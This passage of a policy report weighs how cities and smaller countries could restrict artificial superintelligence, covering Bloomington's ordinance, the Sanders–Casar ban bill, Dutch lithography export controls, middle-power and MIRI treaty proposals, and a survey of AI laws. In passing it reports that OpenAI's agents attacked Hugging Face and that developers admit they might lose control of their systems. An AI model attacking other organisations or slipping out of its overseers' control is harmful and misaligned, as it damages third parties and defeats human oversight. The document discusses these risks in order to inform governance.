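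The council urged officials at every level to learn about the risks, and federal representatives to stop AGI development until someone can guarantee that it poses no risk of extinction. It also wanted international agreements so that other countries would follow the same rules, and it called on other local governments to join in "raising awareness about the dangers posed by AGI" and in developing shared safeguards.

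The resolution binds no one outside city government. Its only order is for the city clerk to send copies to the Indiana legislature, the governor, the state's members of Congress and the president.

Dave Rollo, the councilmember behind the resolution, had proposed a similar moratorium in 2023 but withdrew it after Indiana University had weighed in and the council had debated it for an hour (The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*). The council's unanimity in 2026 probably reflects changes in AI more than any change in Rollo's argument.

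Rollo then sought a law. On November 4 the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to prohibit anyone from distributing or deploying artificial superintelligence within the city. He describes superintelligence as an autonomous system that outperforms people in virtually every cognitive field and improves itself without continuous human supervision. The city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Sandweiss's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) reports that the ban drew ridicule and that local leaders hoped other cities and higher legislatures would pass similar rules.

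Mayor Kerry Thomson signed the June resolution but declined to sign the ordinance. In a statement printed in full in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to regulate them. She found the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling" because the city had recently strengthened its protections against government surveillance. She also did not want to discourage researchers and investors.

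Under Indiana law, the Bloomington mayor's refusal to sign the ordinance counted as a veto, which six of the nine councilmembers can override. The council's first chance to do so was its December 2 meeting, according to *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026). Seven councilmembers had voted for the ordinance, but Rollo told Askins he still hoped to write a version the mayor would sign.

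Thomson's objections on enforcement are hard to answer. A city cannot see which models its residents reach over the internet, and nobody has defined a test for superintelligence that a prosecutor could use in court. The ordinance also does not cover development, so it would not stop a company from training such a system in Bloomington. Rollo could correctly reply that no superintelligence exists yet, so the ban costs local businesses nothing and there is still time to work out the details. But the ordinance does not give other councils a workable law to copy.

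Few places seem to have taken up Bloomington's invitation. The nearest equivalent is *The Berkeley Rule* (Bartlett and Tregub, 2026), which proposes that the city council of Berkeley, California, endorse ten principles on AI. The resemblance is loose, because the principles concern the city's own use of AI, including putting residents first and modernising services, and the proposal came three months before Bloomington's vote.

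### The superintelligence bill in Congress

On September 3, 2026, twelve weeks after Bloomington's resolution, US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill included much of what the resolution had asked for. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled it on September 23 (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

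The bill would do far more than a city could. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes it as a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break it and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

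There is little evidence that a small Indiana city's resolution prompted the bill in Congress, although the dates fit and the resolution did go to Washington. The clerk's copies were for Indiana's members of Congress and the president, and neither of the bill's sponsors represents Indiana. The bill's summary does not mention any city or state. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders gave other reasons for acting: AI companies' leaders were admitting that they might lose control of their systems, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The article also describes his call for a pause as a renewed one.

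A better explanation is that the city and the senator were both responding to the same events and campaign. Bloomington's resolution cites a 2025 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain also had a bill by September, which can be explained without Bloomington's influence.

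The federal bill could also have influenced Bloomington, since the council passed its binding ordinance six weeks after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. But Rollo had been working on the issue since 2023, so the timing is also weak evidence. The definitions differ too. Bloomington's ordinance covers technology that vastly outperforms any human, while the federal bill also covers systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

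### Evidence of influence

A government that acts before others has not necessarily influenced them. If a hundred towns pass a ban in the same year, each for its own reasons, ninety-nine will act after the first. Showing influence requires evidence that at least some of the others would not have acted without the first town's ban.

Shared wording is the easiest evidence of copying to check, especially an unusual definition or a number that could have been set differently. Drafts, hearings and letters can show whether officials knew of the earlier rule. A statement from the adopting government helps, although politicians also credit popular examples after the fact. Evidence of copying is more convincing when the adopter had reasons not to act, such as a large local AI industry or a threat of tariffs.

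| Earlier rule | Later rule | Shared wording | Sign of contact | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act | Same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk | Governor Hochul said her law built on California's | Companies wanted one standard |
| Connecticut's 2024 bill | Colorado's AI law | Similar duties on developers and users | Legislators shared a working group | Bias complaints in many states |
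| New Zealand's ships ban | Treaty of Rarotonga | None on port visits | New Zealand helped negotiate the treaty | French nuclear tests, and an older plan for a zone |
| Bloomington's June resolution | Sanders and Casar's bill | None evident | None evident | Hugging Face attack, and warnings from AI companies |

Of the four cases, only California's influence on New York passes every test, and California is not a small government. The Rarotonga row is less clear than it looks because New Zealand's negotiators may have won other concessions, but the port ban itself did not carry over.

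When many places adopt a rule, researchers can go beyond individual cases and compare similar governments that had more or less contact with the first to adopt it. If those in closer contact acted sooner, even after allowing for their politics and size, copying is a reasonable explanation. There are probably enough data-centre moratoriums for such a study now, but there are too few bans on training or superintelligence.

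Shipan and Volden used this approach in an earlier study, *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), to test whether local antismoking laws led states to pass their own. They did in states with professional legislatures and strong health lobbies. In other states, local laws made state action less likely, apparently because they relieved some of the pressure on the state to act. Indiana's legislature meets for only a few months a year, and the campaign against superintelligence is far less organised than the American health charities. If AI follows the same pattern, a successful ban in Bloomington could make a statewide one less likely.

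## Acting together and withholding supplies

A small government that passes a rule may wait a long time for others to copy it. It can also affect developers who will not cooperate by refusing to supply something they need, or by joining a coalition that penalises the countries where they work. The Netherlands could try both, but New Zealand has nothing to withhold and could only try joining a coalition.

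### The only seller of EUV machines

Dutch leverage over AI comes from ASML's lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML sells EUV machines, which cost more than $200 million each.

The rest of the supply chain is nearly as concentrated, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC makes almost all of them in a few factories, and two South Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for the fast memory these chips use. New Zealand mainly exports dairy products, meat and timber, which developers don't need to train models.

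ASML does not sell to AI developers, so a Dutch refusal to supply its machines could affect them only through chipmakers such as TSMC. Refusing to sell new machines would work slowly, because TSMC could keep making chips with those it already has. Those machines need spare parts and regular servicing by ASML's engineers, so refusing to service them would affect production sooner. Either refusal would also affect makers of phones and laptops, unless the Dutch government could limit which chips TSMC made.

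### How the Dutch controls came about

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials looked into blocking the sale themselves. US law then covered a foreign-made machine bound for China only if American parts made up more than a quarter of its value, and ASML's machine reportedly did not meet that threshold. The officials had to persuade the Dutch government instead, and the licence lapsed in 2019 without renewal. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

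The later controls cover deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that chipmakers can still use to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times.

| Date | What the Dutch government did | What the United States had done |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Let the EUV licence lapse | Lobbied against the sale for more than a year |
| January 2023 | Agreed in Washington, with Japan, to restrict more equipment | Imposed its own controls on China in October 2022 |
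| September 2023 | Began requiring licences for the more advanced DUV machines | Pressed for the rule in those talks |
| Late 2023 | Partly revoked a licence it had already granted | Reportedly asked ASML to cancel some shipments |
| September 2024 | Extended licensing to two older DUV models | Had claimed control over the same models since late 2023 |

The Dutch government has presented these steps as its own decisions. EU law lets a member state control exports for reasons of public security, and the minister who announced the DUV rule named neither China nor ASML in her letter to parliament. Dutch concern about Chinese military use was probably genuine, but every step in the table followed an American request or rule.

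The controls cost the Netherlands less than ASML's investors had feared. Chinese chipmakers stocked up on the older machines they could still buy, and China's share of ASML's sales rose to more than a third in 2024. Three days after the Dutch published their rule in June 2023, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

### Using the machines against American wishes

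The Dutch controls show that a country of 18 million can deny a great power a technology it badly wants, at least with another great power behind it. Nobody has tried to withhold ASML's machines from the United States, and doing so would be much harder. The light source in every EUV machine comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could stop ASML from building the machines. In October 2023 the US government also removed the 25 percent threshold for American content in some lithography equipment, so any American content could bring a machine under its rules. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for much of its defence.

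The dependence is mutual, since Nvidia's best chips need ASML's machines. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, thinks American allies should use this to bargain with Washington. They would keep supplying chips and equipment, and in return their companies would get the best models on the same terms as American companies. If Washington refused, they would turn to China and, as a last resort, sell it the equipment instead. Forethought admits that politicians are far from considering this now. It also suggests that allies could eventually demand a way to disable American data centres, in case the United States broke the deal once it had superintelligence.

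Access to models is a much smaller request than a limit on training them, because a developer gains a customer by granting access but would lose its next product under a training limit. The Dutch government would therefore need more leverage to win a restriction than to win the bargain Forethought describes, and it may not have enough even for the bargain.

### An agreement among middle powers

Middle powers are countries with some international influence that cannot match the United States or China. A 2025 proposal calls for them to form a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, without waiting for either superpower. It describes the likely alternative as a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with one superpower and hopes the winner will respect its sovereignty.

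Members of the agreement would accept limits and inspections at home, under a separate verification system. They would also restrict trade with non-members from the start, by controlling exports of AI hardware and software and limiting imports of AI services. Treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons contain similar trade restrictions.

If an outsider crossed an agreed red line in AI research, the coalition's members would respond together. The penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Because the agreement would fix each penalty in advance, an outsider would know what to expect, and any retaliation would fall on the whole coalition instead of one member.

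In extreme cases, members would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence against it. This claim is the weakest part legally. The United Nations Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a treaty cannot change what non-members have agreed to. The United States and China could also veto Security Council approval.

The drafters justify the claim by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, but the drafters think that whoever first automates AI research will gain a lead that only grows. If so, by the time an actual attack came, nobody could resist it. But if rivals can catch up, as they repeatedly have with individual models, there is much less reason to treat research as an attack.

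### Reaching 20 percent

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, signers would give up almost nothing, so they would not face a superpower's anger alone. Based on IMF forecasts for 2026 and UN population estimates for 2023, members would need a combined GDP of about $25.6 trillion and a population of about 1.62 billion.

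| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.2% | 0.06% | No |
| All states under ten million people | 6.9% | 3.7% | No |
| Those states and the rest of the EU | 22% | 8.5% | GDP only |
| Those under ten million, with India, Germany, Japan and Britain | 21% | 25% | Yes |
| The EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |

About 100 members of the United Nations have fewer than ten million people. If all of them signed, including unlikely partners such as Israel and Belarus, they would reach about a third of the GDP threshold and less than a fifth of the population threshold. Switzerland, Israel, Ireland, Singapore, Norway and Austria produce half of the group's GDP.

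The population requirement is harder to meet. Without India or either superpower, a coalition of all the small states and the EU would still need Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. The EU and India could activate the agreement by themselves, without New Zealand's signature, though 15 of the EU's 27 members are small states.

An activation threshold also gives large holdouts bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only when industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's emissions had joined. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in late 2004, months after the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. India could ask for much more in return for joining an agreement on AI.

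The test is based on GDP and population, not chip production. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together have most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing and equipment, but only 7 percent of world GDP and 2.7 percent of world population. They could put far more pressure on developers than a hundred small states with the same combined GDP, yet they would not be enough to activate the agreement.

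It is also uncertain whether 20 percent would be enough to move a superpower. The EU and India bought about $410 billion of American goods in 2024, or about 1.4 percent of US output. That is half of what five American technology companies plan to spend on AI data centres and other equipment in 2026. An embargo would also cut sales of services and supplies of European goods, so the total damage would be larger. But the drafters accept that a government that thinks superintelligence is within reach might absorb enormous temporary losses to build it first.

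### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's own plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The two would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands and Taiwan would be obvious candidates for a seat, unlike New Zealand.

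The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek's R1. The proposed Southland data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly three hours. The treaty would let people keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. At the training speed assumed for Southland, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations.

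According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would let states carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if sanctions and other measures failed. A country that withdrew would have a year to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and would still face these measures if it then raced to develop superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such a treaty today. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too but without wider enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

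### Can a partial membership be enough?

MIRI argues that the treaty would not need every country to join. Members could refuse to sell outsiders chips or the equipment to make them, and the chips outsiders already owned would wear out and become obsolete. Members would monitor their own data centres, so a developer elsewhere could not secretly rent computers there. They would also forbid their citizens to fund or assist banned research abroad.

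Members would also get benefits, including use of the coalition's computers for approved purposes. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring would cost them more relative to their economies, so it wants the richer members to share the expense.

The argument is persuasive for a coalition that includes both superpowers and the chip-producing countries, but much less so for the middle-power agreement. Epoch AI estimates that more than four-fifths of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and China, and a coalition without those two countries could neither monitor it nor take it away. If Taiwan and South Korea joined, they could cut off new chips but not stop training on existing ones.

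### Pressure on the weakest members

A superpower can deal with a coalition's members one at a time, offering one a tariff cut or threatening to withdraw its troops from another, until enough of them leave. Canada and New Zealand gave up digital taxes when Washington objected, and those taxes would have annoyed American companies much less than an embargo would.

A coalition of the EU and India would fall below the GDP threshold if it lost any one of India, Germany, France, Italy, Spain or the Netherlands. If each had a 90 percent chance of resisting American pressure, independently of the others, the chance of all six holding out would be only 53 percent.

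The proposal's drafters conceded that their first version did not deal with this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. They also argue that a government would be hard to tempt if it believed superintelligence would end its independence or kill its citizens. That is probably right, but the coalition would need members that already believe this when it starts, because a government that joined mainly for trade benefits could leave for better ones.

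### Leicht's case for access first

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks middle powers should regulate how people use AI instead of trying to constrain frontier developers. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act and would find it politically difficult to enforce the rules against American companies. He also argues that no treaty can bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. In his view, European technology rules used to spread partly because few American politicians paid attention to them, and that is no longer true.

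Leicht worries mainly that countries without frontier models will suffer the disruption AI causes while gaining few of its benefits. He wants them to build data centres for American developers in exchange for access to every model on sale in the United States. He prefers contracts with companies to agreements with Washington, because a company with billions invested abroad would lobby against a cutoff. He also wants governments to stop foreign investors from buying up their chip equipment and advanced manufacturing firms, which he expects to become more valuable as AI improves.

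Leicht's fallback is a frontier model built by allied countries, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. New Zealand's share, by size of economy, would be about $3.5 billion if it split the cost with the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would pay. The project would also create another developer that a future agreement would have to restrain.

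Leicht is more convincing about the politics of 2026 than the proponents of a coalition are. The June order that shut off Fable 5 showed how exposed foreign users are, and governments can negotiate access now. But a data centre built under a deal for access would be a weak means of control. The host government could in theory close it to enforce a limit on training, but it would lose the access it had bargained for, much as Palau would have lost American money by keeping its nuclear rule. The deal might therefore protect a country from a cutoff but make it less willing to restrict AI.

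Schwab and colleagues reply more cautiously that nobody could yet judge Leicht's critique from published work, because existing surveys listed countries' AI policies but did not record what each policy required or who had to comply.

### The cost of waiting

A country could try to combine the two approaches by securing access now and using its leverage for restraint later, but by then it may be too late. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, describes several developments that would weaken governments' power to stop advanced AI, some almost impossible to reverse.

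Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four years at the slow end of that range, and in a little over one year at the fast end. A treaty's training limit would have to keep falling, and eventually small groups of chips that nobody monitors would be enough to train such a model.

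Training a dangerous model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open-weight models fit into about a terabyte, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore thinks governments must act before anyone trains such a model. Nobody knows exactly when models will become dangerous, so he thinks governments should prepare early.

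Barnett wants governments to track AI chips, develop ways to monitor how people use them, and keep chip manufacturing in a few places, but he does not ask them to halt development now. Smaller countries can help with all three, and the Dutch controls already help keep manufacturing concentrated. Forethought's threat to sell lithography machines to China would work against these aims, since China could use EUV machines to make advanced chips that no Western government could track or withhold. Data centres for foreign developers are less of a problem on this view, because large sites are easier to monitor than chips scattered among many owners.

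Barnett's paper also points to a limit on what ASML could achieve on its own. If developers can train dangerous models on chips they already have, withholding new machines will no longer stop them, even if those machines become more valuable commercially every year, as Leicht expects.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Any of these coalitions would have little existing law to build on. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, not including New Zealand, and found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies. Seven of the jurisdictions have no binding law on the subject. Japan is one of them, though an expert there told the team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

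| Area | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | 136 provisions, of which six are binding | Only the EU and South Korea oblige developers to test |
| Prohibitions | 127, mostly on particular uses | No threshold of ability that triggers a ban |
| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions | No binding duty on developers outside the EU |

South Korea has a testing duty, contrary to the paper's headline finding that only the EU has one. Only one of the prohibitions covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking. More than half do not assign anyone to detect violations. A coalition that wanted common red lines on the most dangerous abilities would have almost no national law to build on.

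Enforcement is even weaker. The survey lists 31 public bodies created specifically for AI, and only four have enforcement powers on paper: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan commissioner who exists only in a draft bill. Britain's AI Security Institute can test the models that companies choose to submit, but it cannot make companies change them. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries could fix many of these gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement.

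The EU and India, which could together activate the middle-power agreement, differ widely in how much of their AI policy is binding. Only the EU has a general AI law that is binding in all four areas the survey covers. Brazil also has many binding rules, but they come from its criminal, judicial and electoral law. India has one binding provision, on what online platforms must report to the authorities.
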